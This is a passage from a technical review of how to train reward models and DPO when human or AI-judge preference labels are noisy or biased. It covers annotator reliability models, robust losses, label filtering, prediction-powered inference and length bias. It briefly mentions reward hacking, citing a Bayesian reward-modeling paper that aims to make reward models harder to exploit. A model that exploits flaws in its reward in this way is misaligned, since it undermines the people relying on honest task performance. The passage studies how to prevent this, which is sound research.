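MultiPref has multiple labels per comparison, which makes the full Dawid–Skene method possible. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, July 2026) uses it in a method named RGPO. Each annotator has a confusion matrix for the labels A, B and tie. The matrix can show, for example, that an annotator often chooses a tie even when one answer is better. Her reliability score is the average of her chances of choosing correctly when the true label is A, B or tie, so random guessing gives 0.33.

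The 227 annotators had an average score of 0.646, and most scored between 0.5 and 0.8. A few scored below 0.4, mainly because they had labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate. RGPO classified 29% of comparisons as ties, compared with 12% when the labels were combined with equal weight. Training leaves ties out, so RGPO discarded about 1,750 comparisons that equal weighting would have kept.

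RGPO then weights the remaining comparisons by how strongly the reliable annotators agree. It calculates the share of reliability-weighted votes for each answer, ignoring ties, and converts the shares into a consistency score s, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for unanimity. The training weight is

(tanh(s/λ) + 1) / 2

where λ is a setting that controls how quickly the weight rises. At λ = 1, an evenly split comparison gets a weight of 0.5 and a unanimous one 0.88, so contested comparisons still have a good deal of influence.

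Huang and colleagues trained two models with three methods on two datasets and recorded three scores for each combination, 36 in all. RGPO raised 32 of the scores, 15 of them by a statistically significant amount. The other four, all for the model Qwen2.5-7B, fell by at most 1.1 percentage points. The largest improvements came where ordinary training had sharply lowered the model's score. On the HelpSteer2 dataset, one method cut Llama-3-8B's score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, from 36.9% to 6.1%. With RGPO, the score was 26.1%, still lower than before training.

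A series of tests on Llama-3-8B with DPO and MultiPref helps to show where the gains come from.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weight for all annotators | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| The same, without the least confident labels | 38.7% | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| RGPO without reliability estimates | 39.0% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
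| RGPO without consistency weights | 40.1% | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the improvement came from estimating reliability, and the consistency weights helped only in combination with it. But dropping the comparisons that annotators had felt least sure about achieved about half of the gain on Arena-Hard, so part of RGPO's benefit may come from removing unclear comparisons, regardless of who labelled them. The HelpSteer2 results also suggest this. That dataset has no annotator identities, so the researchers treated the first label on each comparison as coming from one annotator, the second from another, and so on. RGPO still raised most scores, even though each assumed annotator may combine labels from many people.

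AI judges produced all the benchmark scores for both RGPO and RE-PO, so the results show that reweighting human labels leads to answers that an AI judge prefers. The scores don't measure whether the new labels are closer to expert judgments, but a trusted set of a few hundred comparisons could test this.

### Why agreement can't settle who is right

In the three-source example, (2p_1 − 1)² came to 0.64. The square root could be 0.8, which gives an accuracy of 90%, or −0.8, which gives 10%. If the first source is right 10% of the time and the other two 40% of the time, all three agree exactly as often as before.

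Trust coefficients have the same problem. Reversing the sign of every score and every coefficient leaves α_k × (r_A − r_B) unchanged, so every label is as probable as before. The labels therefore fit equally well whether most annotators are careful and a few get everything backwards, or those few are right and everyone else has it backwards. Collecting more labels can't show which is true, and an AI system trained on the wrong set of scores would learn to produce the worst answers it can.

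Hosseini and colleagues break the tie by assuming that reliable sources outnumber reversed ones. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, starts by trusting every source equally and giving everything a score of zero. The first labels then move the scores in the direction most sources favour. After that, sources that agree with this direction gain trust, and the coefficients of sources that consistently oppose it become negative.

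They tested this on simulated comparisons with four sources, each labelling 256 different pairs. Reliable sources followed the true scores, guessing sources chose at random, and reversed sources followed the reverse of the true scores. The table shows how often the learned scores ran in the same direction as the true scores in 200 runs, and how much worse the same method usually did when it started from large random scores.

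| Sources | Starting from zero | Starting from random scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three reliable, one guessing | 100% | 18% |
| Three reliable, one reversed | 100% | 36% |
| One reliable, three reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

With ten sources, the method was right about 99% of the time when reliable sources outnumbered reversed ones. When the numbers were equal, it did about as well as chance, and when reversed sources were the majority, it learned their reversed scores.

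The researchers then trained simulated robots on labels from three reliable sources and one source whose labels were reversed. On a task of sweeping an object into a target area, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the true scores. Standard preference training almost never succeeded, and a competing method that filters out suspicious labels one at a time succeeded about half as often as TriTrust-PBRL. When the fourth source gave random labels instead, every method learned the task and the differences were smaller.

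A source that reverses its labels can even be more useful than one that guesses. In a walking task with only 500 comparisons, two reliable and three guessing sources produced a score of 263. Replacing one guessing source with a reversed one raised the score to 533. Few human annotators are likely to be wrong so consistently, though. When a simulated source reversed its labels only some of the time, its coefficient stayed near zero or slightly above, so the method gave it little weight.

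A trusted set can show whether the learned scores are reversed without assuming anything about the majority. Suppose the scores pick the better answer 80% of the time if they point the right way and 20% if they are reversed. Checking them against 11 target judgments and going with the more common result then identifies the right direction about 99% of the time. At the illustrative $217 per expert comparison, this would cost about $2,400. So few judgments are enough because they answer only one yes-or-no question. If the scores are right in general but wrong about long answers, 11 comparisons will probably not reveal it. Detecting that error requires buying target judgments on pairs where length and quality conflict.

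### Asking people to predict each other's answers

Another way to find out when the majority is wrong, without a trusted set, is to ask people to predict how others will answer as well as to give their own answer. For example, someone who knows only that Philadelphia is a large city in Pennsylvania may say it is the state capital and expect most others to agree. Someone who knows that the capital is Harrisburg will say it isn't, but may also expect many people to get it wrong. The predictions can therefore reveal that one side knows something the other doesn't.

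The *surprisingly popular* method asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will choose it. It selects the answer that more people chose than the group predicted on average. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) gives an example. Suppose 80% of people see evidence for A when A is true, and 70% see evidence for A when B is true. Everyone knows these percentages and initially considers A and B equally likely.

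In this example, 80% of people choose A if A is true and 70% choose it if B is true, so a majority vote selects A either way. People who choose A give it a 53% chance of being true, so they predict that 75.3% of the group will choose it. The others give A a 40% chance and predict 74%. The average prediction for A is therefore about 75% in both cases. If B is true, only 70% choose A, so B gets more votes than predicted and the method selects it as the surprisingly popular answer. If A is true, 80% choose A, which is more than predicted, so the method selects A.

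McCoy and Prelec built a statistical model on this principle and tested it on 490 items from seven studies. The tasks included naming state capitals, estimating art prices and diagnosing skin lesions. The model made 27% fewer errors than a majority vote, and the simple rule performed about as well. When the researchers withheld the predictions from the model, its answers nearly matched the majority's, so the improvement came from the extra question.

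The method could suit a pair of answers in which the longer one contains a hidden error. If 60% of annotators choose the longer answer but the group predicted that 75% would, the shorter one is surprisingly popular, probably because those who spotted the error expected others to miss it. But the method needs good predictions, and it fails if everybody predicts 50% every time. It also needs enough annotators. With four, the share who choose either answer can only be a multiple of 25%, and reliably telling 70% from 75% takes more than 300. The seven studies had between 20 and 51 participants each, so the gaps on their questions were presumably often wider. Because it needs groups of that size, the method is more practical for settling a few important disputes than for labelling thousands of comparisons.

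### When there is more than one true preference

All seven studies used questions with a correct answer. Dawid–Skene, Crowd-BT and the trust coefficient also assume that each question has one, but many preference questions don't. Suppose that 70 of 100 annotators consistently like short answers and the other 30 consistently like detailed ones. On pairs that differ only in this respect, an ordinary reward model learns to score the short answer 0.85 higher, which reproduces the 70:30 split. A model with trust coefficients can fit the labels better by giving negative trust to the 30 who like detail. It then counts their votes for detail as votes for brevity, so its scores imply that nearly everyone prefers short answers.

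Hosseini and colleagues warn of this, and say that negative trust is appropriate only if annotators share an underlying goal. Huang and colleagues reply that their hidden "true preference" is a statistical summary of many opinions and needn't be objectively correct. That defends the summary but not the reliability scores, because if the summary is only the prevailing opinion, an annotator's score measures how conventional her opinions are, and RGPO gives less weight to people with unconventional ones. This is a realistic concern for MultiPref, the dataset that both RGPO and RE-PO used, because many of its disagreements are about length or formatting. It would be worse for the gang-related language in Xu and Jurgens's survey, where a few community members might know more than a larger number of academics.

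One response is to measure reliability only on questions where people should agree. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, study users who have different goals but all want to avoid unsafe behaviour. They prove that with unlimited data, a single reward model learns to score safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour if every user cares enough about safety. On everything else, the model can learn one group's whole ranking if that group is large enough. With ten possible behaviours, this always happens when the group supplies over 90% of the labels. A share just above 60% is enough if, whenever the groups disagree about the order of two behaviours, the larger group ranks at least five others between them.

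In Lin and Brown's simulations, a majority that supplied ten times as much data as the others pulled the scores towards its own goals, but the model still learned to avoid unsafe behaviour. Their proposed method, which learns separate skills from different users' preferences and then combines those skills for new tasks, handled unequal amounts of data much better. The same distinction between users' own goals and safety suggests scoring annotators' reliability on factual errors and safety violations, but not on their views about length or tone.

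Another response is to score answers separately for each person. Liu and colleagues describe reward models that take information about the annotator as an input, so two people can prefer different answers without either being wrong. To save data, these models are built on the assumption that preferences vary along only a few dimensions, which lets them learn about one person from others with similar preferences.

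A third approach is to represent several hidden preferences in one model. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model for simulated robots that combines four scoring components, called experts, with a router that sets how much each one counts for a given sequence of movements. On six movement tasks with labels from 100 crowd workers, robots trained with this model scored 84.3 on average, compared with 77.4 for a similar model with one component. With labels from only ten workers, the two models did about equally well, which fits the idea that several components help when opinions vary. On a door-opening task, where workers largely used the same criterion, the single-component model did better, with a success rate of 80.8% against 74.7%.

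PrefMoE only partly answers the objection. The router's input is the robot's movements, not who is judging them, so the model can apply different standards to different situations but still gives every pair a single probability. If 70 people prefer short answers and 30 prefer detailed ones to the same request, it has to average their preferences like any other reward model. The researchers also measured success by how well the robots performed a predefined task, which is a single standard.

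Models that do keep groups apart have the opposite weakness, since they can treat a shared mistake as a matter of taste. Some annotators choose longer answers because they like detail, and others because they can't check the facts and length looks thorough. Both groups are consistent and agree among themselves, so a model with several hidden preferences could learn both patterns equally well. Telling the mistake from the taste still requires some of these annotators to check the facts.

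## Correcting for random errors and for systematic bias

Rating annotators requires a record of who gave each label, and many preference datasets don't have one. But a developer may know roughly how often the labels are wrong, or which way they are biased. If annotators click the wrong answer at random one time in five, a change to the training loss can remove the effect of those errors on average. If an AI judge favours long answers, collecting more of its labels won't correct the bias, but a set of trusted labels can show how far off its results are.

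### A loss that allows for random errors

Suppose every label has the same chance ε of being reversed by accident. Write loss(A) for the ordinary loss when the label says A is better, and loss(B) when it says B is. The aim is a corrected loss that, averaged over the accidents, equals the loss the correct label would have given. Let a be the corrected loss for a label that says A and b the one for a label that says B. If A is the correct label, the dataset shows A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε, which requires

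(1 − ε)·a + ε·b = loss(A)

If B is the correct label, the same reasoning requires

ε·a + (1 − ε)·b = loss(B)

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, eliminates b and leaves

a = ((1 − ε)·loss(A) − ε·loss(B)) / (1 − 2ε)

The formula for b is the same with A and B swapped. Robust DPO, which Hosseini and colleagues list among the methods for unreliable labels, makes this correction to the DPO loss.

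Suppose ε = 0.2 and the reward model gives A a probability of 0.75. The ordinary loss is 0.29 if the label is A and 1.39 if it is B. The corrected losses are −0.08 and 1.75. If A is the correct label, the dataset will have A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, so the corrected loss averages 0.29, the same as the ordinary loss with error-free labels.

The corrected loss is right on average but noisier, because the gap between the two possible values has grown from 1.10 to 1.83. To see what this costs in labels, let p be the share of error-free labels that would favour A on some comparison. Accidental reversals change that share to

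q = ε + (1 − 2ε)·p

We recover p by subtracting ε from the observed share and dividing by 1 − 2ε, which also increases the sampling error by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε). Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so on a close comparison, replacing one clean label takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² noisy ones. That is about 2.8 labels when ε = 0.2 and 25 when ε = 0.4.

It takes more noisy labels to match a clean one when the comparison isn't close. If 95% of error-free labels would favour A, clean labels hardly vary, and matching each one takes about ten noisy ones. Still, if noisy labels cost a tenth as much as clean ones, the 2.8 needed to match a clean label in a close comparison are a bargain, provided their errors are random.

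Without the correction, random reversals make score differences too small, though they usually leave the answers in the right order. If 20% of labels are reversed, a pair where 75% of error-free labels would favour A has only 65% in favour, and the learned score difference falls from 1.1 to 0.62. No share can rise above 80%, so the difference can't exceed 1.39 however much better A is. The language model then gets too little reward for large improvements, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model counts for more than the designer intended.

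### Robust DPO and label smoothing

*Label smoothing*, which conservative DPO uses, combines the same two losses but adds them:

(1 − ε)·loss(label) + ε·loss(opposite label)

A developer can also put the flip rate inside the Bradley–Terry formula, as Crowd-BT does, but with the same reliability for every annotator. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) explains how this method relates to robust DPO and label smoothing. Putting the flip rate inside the formula gives the exact probability of the recorded labels, robust DPO gives an unbiased correction, and label smoothing gives an upper limit on the exact loss. The table compares the three methods when annotators reverse 20% of labels.

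| Loss | Label says A, model gives A 75% | Label says B, model gives A 75% | Score difference learned where 75% of error-free labels favour A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.29 | 1.39 | 0.62 |
| Robust DPO | −0.08 | 1.75 | 1.10 |
| Flip rate inside the formula | 0.43 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Label smoothing | 0.51 | 1.17 | 0.36 |

Label smoothing makes the score difference even smaller than ordinary training does, so it doesn't undo the effect of the errors, but it does prevent overconfidence. With ε = 0.2, the smoothed loss for a single label is lowest when the model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.8, so raising the probability further increases the loss.

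Robust DPO has the opposite weakness. Its loss for a single label falls without limit as the score difference grows, reaching −3.3 at a difference of 10. Labels for B on similar comparisons normally limit the difference. But a large model that can memorize individual comparisons may keep increasing each difference, so label smoothing could be safer for long training runs.

Robust DPO also needs the right value of ε. If the true rate is 0.2 and the developer assumes 0.1, the model learns a score difference of 0.79 instead of 1.1 on the pair in the table, which is still better than no correction. Assuming 0.3 is more dangerous. On a pair where 95% of error-free labels would favour A, the correction estimates that share at 118%, and training increases the score difference without limit.

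One way to measure ε is to include some pairs where one answer is plainly better and count how often annotators choose the worse one. Asking annotators the same question twice is less suitable, because annotators with weak preferences sometimes change their answers. The Bradley–Terry model already accounts for these changes, so including them in ε would correct for them twice.

### Judging each label separately

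Using a single flip rate means treating every label as equally likely to be wrong. RAPL (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2025) instead estimates how reliable each judgment is and weights the labels accordingly when training a reward model. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, similarly adjusts the Bradley–Terry formula for how closely an annotator's feedback is expected to match their real preferences. In a setting where annotators were likely to make mistakes, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods.

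This could happen if each comparison, instead of each annotator, had its own trust coefficient. Suppose the coefficient is 1 for pairs that are easy to check and 0.2 for pairs where a long answer may hide an error. When two answers have equal scores, a label on an easy pair changes the score difference five times as much as a label on a hard pair. The reward model therefore learns how much to value accuracy mainly from pairs where annotators could see the errors, and it can apply this to the hard pairs too. The method depends on a good estimate of which pairs are hard.

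Like *RE-PO*, other methods look for labels that contradict the model's own predictions. Luo and colleagues' RW-DPO uses the Crowd-BT formula but gives each comparison, instead of each annotator, its own reliability weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, 0.5 removes the label's influence, and 0 reverses the label. Because unrestricted weights could discount or reverse any label, a penalty keeps each weight at exactly 1 unless the model's prediction strongly contradicts the label. Training starts with an ordinary DPO run, then alternates between updating the weights and retraining the model.

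Luo and colleagues reversed 10% to 30% of the labels in a dataset and found that RW-DPO's win rate didn't fall as the share grew. RW-DPO also beat ordinary DPO trained on the original labels, so it must do more than offset the reversals. The original labels may have contained errors, or giving less weight to surprising labels may help even when they are correct.

How well any such method can find errors depends on how far apart the answers are. Luo and colleagues prove that even if the true score difference d is known, and a label is as likely to be reversed as not, the best possible test for a reversal is wrong with probability

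1 / (1 + exp(|d|))

That is 25% for a score difference of 1.1 and 1.8% for a difference of 4. Finding every reversed label in a dataset of 10,000 comparisons requires score differences of about 9, the natural logarithm of 10,000.

The problem remains when reversals are less common. For example, if annotators reverse 20 of 100 labels on pairs where 75% of error-free labels would favour A, then 20 of the 80 intact labels and 15 of the 20 reversed labels favour B. A label for B is therefore more likely to be intact than reversed, even though A is the better answer. At a score difference of 4, by contrast, 93% of the labels that contradict the better answer are reversals.

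### Dropping suspect labels

Filtering methods discard suspect labels. Many rely on the fact that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize individual mistakes, so wrong labels tend to have the highest losses early in training. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) trains two reward models side by side, each reviewing the labels the other selected. In its experiments, a language model did better with a reward model trained only on high-quality labels than with one trained on the full, noisy dataset.

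A filter can improve a dataset even if many of the labels it removes are correct. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and a filter removes 80% of the wrong labels and 10% of the correct ones. A third of the 2,400 labels it removes are correct, but the error rate among the remaining 7,600 falls from 20% to about 5%. On close comparisons, the exchange rate above makes the full dataset worth about 3,600 clean labels and the filtered one about 6,100. This assumes that the filter removes correct labels at random. If the correct labels it removes come mostly from unusual requests or people with minority tastes, the reward model will do worse on those cases.

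Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, filter labels by comparing them with the model's predictions for similar answers. Their method, SelectiveRM, uses single answers labelled good or bad instead of pairs. A language model turns each answer and its request into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. The cost of matching label i to prediction j is

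(distance between texts i and j)² + loss(label i, prediction j)

A label is a poor match if it contradicts the model's predictions for similar answers. SelectiveRM uses *optimal transport*, the mathematics of finding the best overall matching, to match only a fraction of the data, such as 80% if 20% of the labels are expected to be wrong. It trains on the matched labels and repeats the process as the predictions improve.

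Pan and colleagues reversed 20% of the training labels in three public datasets and left the test labels unchanged. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the test labels that each trained model explained.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| Loss corrected for flip rates | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.668 |
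| Two models filtering for each other | 0.119 | 0.416 | 0.671 |
| ILDE, which smooths labels | 0.275 | 0.456 | 0.752 |
| SelectiveRM without text similarity | 0.279 | 0.450 | 0.751 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

The simple loss correction did little better than ordinary training, even though the added errors had fixed flip rates, which it is designed to handle. Most of SelectiveRM's gain comes from dropping labels, and comparing similar texts adds a little more. SelectiveRM was only slightly better than ILDE, which smooths labels instead of dropping them.

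The benefits were also modest in chatbots trained with the reward models. On HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, the share of responses that an AI judge rated safe rose from 72.7% to 74.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 95.3% to 96.5% for LLaMA2-7B.

### How many public labels are wrong?

SelectiveRM sets the fraction it drops using an estimate of how many labels are wrong. Pan and colleagues made this estimate with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels conflicting with a trained model's confident predictions.

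| Dataset | Who gave the labels | Share flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

HH-RLHF is a widely used comparison dataset that Anthropic published, and SHP is based on Reddit votes. If 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF were really wrong, the dataset would be close to useless, since random labels would be wrong 50% of the time.

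A flag shows only that a label contradicts a model's prediction, and the model may be wrong. Even a perfect model would contradict many accurate labels. If 65% of people prefer A and 35% prefer B, the best single prediction is A, so every label from the 35% who prefer B looks like an error. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators disagree mostly over things like style and unclear requests.

The figure for HH-RLHF may also have been inflated by how Cleanlab processed the data. The count of 321,600 items is twice the number of comparisons in the dataset's training set, which suggests that the program evaluated each answer separately. A good answer that lost to a better one would then look like a labelling mistake.

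A low figure can also be misleading, because a model trained on an AI judge's labels learns the judge's consistent biases and has no basis for flagging them. The 6.1% for UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, is therefore weak evidence that those labels are accurate. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that SelectiveRM could fail if errors follow a pattern that looks like a real preference.

### When errors depend on the item

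Annotators probably make more mistakes on long technical answers than on short simple ones. Suppose they reverse 5% of labels on easy pairs and 35% on hard ones, and a developer corrects all the labels using the average error rate of 20%. Where 75% of error-free labels would favour answer A, the model should learn a score difference of 1.1 for both easy and hard pairs, but it learns 1.95 for the easy pairs and 0.51 for the hard ones.

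*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues) adapts DPO to errors of this kind. According to Luo and colleagues, the method uses features of each comparison to predict the chance that its label was reversed, and its estimates are reliable only if that prediction model is right. The labels alone can't confirm this. If 65% of labels on a pair favour A, the true share could be 65% with no errors, 75% with a fifth of labels reversed, or 95% with a third reversed.

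Correcting for the wrong kind of error can be worse than making no correction. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise In Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* tested a leading noise-robust method on simulated control tasks where errors depended on features of the behaviour. The method's performance dropped sharply in some settings.

A correction for random errors can strengthen a systematic bias. In the earlier example, 60% of hurried annotators choose a longer answer that contains a hidden mistake. Correcting for a 20% flip rate raises that answer's estimated share from 60% to 67%, because the formula assumes that random errors made a real majority look smaller. The score difference in favour of the wrong answer grows from 0.41 to 0.69.

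### Correcting an average with a trusted set

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes systematic bias from an average without assuming anything about how the errors arise. It uses cheap scores on many items and target judgments on a random sample of them:

corrected average = (average cheap score on all items) − (average of cheap score minus target score on the trusted set)

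Suppose an AI judge compares a new model with an old one on 10,000 requests, and the new model wins 62% of the time. Experts then compare the two models on 200 more requests from the same source, and on these the AI judge's win rate for the new model is 5 percentage points higher than the experts'. The corrected win rate is 62 − 5 = 57%.

The uncertainty comes mostly from the trusted set. Suppose the judge and the experts disagree on 50 of the 200 requests. In 30 cases only the judge prefers the new model, and in the other 20 only the experts do, which gives the gap of 10 requests, or 5 points. Counting these cases as +1 and −1, and agreements as 0, the gap has a variance of 0.2475. The judge's own verdicts have a variance of 0.62 × 0.38, or 0.2356. The standard error of the corrected rate is

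√(0.2475/200 + 0.2356/10,000) = 0.036

The 95% confidence interval extends about 7 points either way, from 50% to 64%, which barely supports the conclusion that the new model is better. Having the judge label another 90,000 requests would narrow the interval by only about a tenth of a point on each side.

Ignoring the judge and using only the 200 expert judgments would give almost the same interval, 6.9 points either way. The method pays off only if the judge usually agrees with the experts on individual items. A later refinement avoids doing worse than the experts alone by giving the judge less influence:

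corrected average = (experts' average on the trusted set) + λ × (judge's average on all items − judge's average on the trusted set)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the experts', and is about 0.49 in this example. The table gives the margin of error for judges with the same 5-point gap but different rates of disagreement.

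| Requests where judge and experts disagree | Original method | With the best λ | Experts alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11% | ±4.6 points | ±4.4 points | ±6.9 points |
| 25% | ±7.0 points | ±6.0 points | ±6.9 points |
| 34% | ±8.1 points | ±6.6 points | ±6.9 points |

The last row matches the automated grader for GDPval, which agreed with experts 66% of the time. A judge like that adds almost nothing to 200 expert judgments. The judge in the first row makes the same 200 judgments as informative as about 440 or more expert judgments alone.

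The correction also depends on a representative trusted set. If experts judge only short requests because those are quicker, the measured gap may not apply to long ones. Any bias the experts share remains, since the method moves the judge's average towards theirs.

### An average and its parts

The corrected 57% doesn't show which verdicts are wrong. In the example, the judge and the experts disagree on 50 requests, but the correction uses only the net difference of 10. A judge that was wrong equally often in each direction would need no correction to its average, but would still give bad labels for training.

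Opposite errors can also partly cancel in the average. Suppose the judge overstates the new model's win rate by 15 points when its answer is longer and understates it by 5 points when its answer is shorter, and the two cases are equally common. Subtracting 5 points everywhere corrects the average, but the win rate is still 10 points too high for longer answers and 10 points too low for shorter ones.

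Measuring the gap separately in each group solves this but makes the estimates less precise. With 100 trusted items per group and disagreement on a quarter of them, each gap has a margin of error of about 10 points. Splitting the data further widens that margin, so it helps to know in advance which biases to look for.

### Adjusting for length

Length is the bias that researchers most often adjust for. The usual method adds a length term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

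P(judge prefers A) = sigmoid(quality difference + b × length difference)

After estimating b from the judge's verdicts, one sets the length difference to zero and recalculates the win rate. Suppose the new model wins 62% of the time, its answers are 100 words longer, and b is 0.3 per 100 words. A win rate of 62% corresponds to a total of 0.49 inside the formula. Subtracting 0.3 for length leaves 0.19, or a win rate of 55%.

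AlpacaEval 2 adjusts its win rates in roughly this way, and the adjustment can change how large an improvement looks. In tests on Llama-3-8B, RGPO, which weights annotators by estimated reliability, beat equal weighting by 1.2 points before the adjustment and by 2.7 points after it. Length seems to have accounted for more of equal weighting's wins than of RGPO's.

The adjustment treats the whole effect of length as bias, which is often wrong. An answer may be longer because it covers something the other one misses, and removing the effect of length then removes part of the effect of quality. To find out how much of b is bias, one can estimate b again from target judgments. If experts with time to check also favour longer answers, with b = 0.1, only the remaining 0.2 is bias, and the adjusted win rate is 57% instead of 55%.

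Another option is an experiment that varies the length of answers while keeping their content as similar as possible, as Yang and colleagues tried to do with legal answers. Either way, the result may apply only to one kind of request, because extra length may be padding in a reply to a simple question but necessary in a legal brief.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, try to correct for length and style without measuring them. Their reward model describes each answer by a set of factors, none of them negative, and the score is

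r = θ_1 × Φ_1 + … + θ_K × Φ_K

where θ_k is how strongly factor k is present in the answer and Φ_k is how much that factor counts for answers in general. Training pushes most of these numbers towards zero. The hope is that features such as length will separate from features such as accuracy, and that the misleading ones will drop out.

Duan and colleagues report that this makes the reward model harder to exploit and more reliable on unfamiliar data. But a preference for few factors removes the ones that explain little, and length often explains a lot. If annotators consistently choose longer answers, a length factor predicts their labels well and is likely to remain.

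### Calibrating AI judges

An AI judge can give a probability instead of a verdict. The judge is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that when it gives A a 70% chance, the target judgment favours A 70% of the time. Uncalibrated judges are a poor source of training labels because a developer can't tell their reliable verdicts from their guesses.

The standard correction fits a simple formula to a trusted set. It converts the judge's probability to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and then estimates two numbers, a and b:

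calibrated probability = sigmoid(a + b × log-odds)

Suppose a judge is right only 75% of the time when its stated confidence is 90%, and it has no overall lean towards the first or second answer, so a = 0. The log-odds are 2.20 for 90% and 1.10 for 75%, so b = 1.10/2.20 = 0.5. The same formula corrects a stated confidence of 99% to about 91%.

This makes the judge less overconfident but doesn't reverse any of its verdicts, because with a = 0 the calibrated probability is above 50% whenever the original was. Adding terms for known biases can reverse verdicts. Suppose the trusted set shows that the judge overrates longer answers by 0.5 in calibrated log-odds per 100 extra words. If the judge gives A a 60% chance and A is 100 words longer, the formula gives sigmoid(0.20 − 0.50), or 43%, and B becomes the preferred answer.

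Unlike the correction to an average, this one changes individual labels, but it corrects only the biases that the formula includes. For example, the AI judge in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* chose personalized answers too often, and a term for personalization might have helped correct its labels.

The right probability also depends on what the judge is meant to predict. If 70% of people would prefer A after careful thought, a judge calibrated to the whole population should assign A a probability of 70%. If the trusted set records only the majority's choice, its labels omit the minority's view, and a judge calibrated to them should assign A a probability close to 100%.

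### Carrying the correction into training

The idea behind prediction-powered inference also works for a training loss, since a loss is an average too:

corrected loss = (average loss with the cheap labels on all items) + (average of loss with the target label minus loss with the cheap label, on the trusted set)

If the trusted set is a random sample, this equals, on average, the loss we would get from target judgments on every item. Good statistical theory supports this method for simple reward models. Liu and colleagues show that when each answer has a fixed list of features, fitting the Bradley–Terry model is a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features, and prediction-powered inference covers logistic regression.

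Large models are harder. On trusted items where the cheap label is right, the correction is zero. Where it is wrong, the difference between the two losses works out to

−(target answer's score − other answer's score)

This term has no lower limit and always falls as the target answer's score rises, a weakness it shares with robust DPO. The correction also comes from very few comparisons. If there are 10,000 cheap labels and 200 target judgments, and the two disagree on a quarter of the 200 pairs, it comes from only 50 pairs, each counting as much as 50 cheap labels. That may be enough to show that a model with ten features gives too much weight to length, but a language model with billions of parameters can memorize all 50 pairs.

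A more cautious approach is to train the reward model on cheap labels as usual, then use the trusted set to fit a few corrections to its scores, such as one for length and one for confident tone. This limits the risk of memorization, but it can fix only the biases someone thought to correct for.

*DORM*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, learns how much weight to give each label. It sets initial weights according to how uncertain the model is and how much its predictions disagree, trains a reward model with those weights, and then adjusts them to improve the model's predictions on a separate validation set. If the validation set contains target judgments, labels that teach the model to favour length for its own sake should lose weight, even if most annotators gave such labels. If it contains only more of the same cheap labels, the weights will favour whatever predicts those labels best, including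 the annotators' shared mistakes.

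## Dividing a budget between cheap and expensive labels

A trusted set has to come out of the same budget as the cheap labels, so a buyer must decide how many of each to buy and which comparisons to send to the experts. Even with only one kind of label, the buyer must decide how to divide annotators' time between new comparisons and ones that someone has already judged.

### New items or repeated labels

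Suppose a budget covers 3,000 crowd labels, each right 80% of the time. If every label goes to a different comparison, the model gets 3,000 examples, and 20% of them are wrong. If each comparison gets three labels, a majority vote cuts the error rate to about 10%, but the model gets only 1,000 examples.

Khetan and colleagues worked out when single labels are better, assuming that unlabelled items cost nothing and that all workers make random errors at the same rate. For a fixed number of labels, their upper limit on how far the trained model falls short of the best possible one is proportional to

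√r / (1 − 2β)

where r is the number of labels per item and β is the average probability that those labels still leave on the wrong answer. The table gives the value of this formula for workers of different accuracy.

| Workers' accuracy | One label per item | Three labels per item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 82.5% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 70% | 6.3 | 4.7 |

When labellers are more than 82.5% accurate, the upper limit on the model's error is lower with one label per item. The InstructGPT contractors would be just above that threshold if their errors were independent. Actual error can be below the limit, though, and in Khetan and colleagues' experiments single labels gave better results even at much lower accuracies. In one test, only about one simulated worker in five was reliable and the rest guessed among ten categories, yet labelling each picture once gave the best model.

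That result depended on the training method, which can estimate workers' reliability from only one label per item. With Dawid–Skene, which can't do this, the model improved when the number of labels per item rose from one to five.

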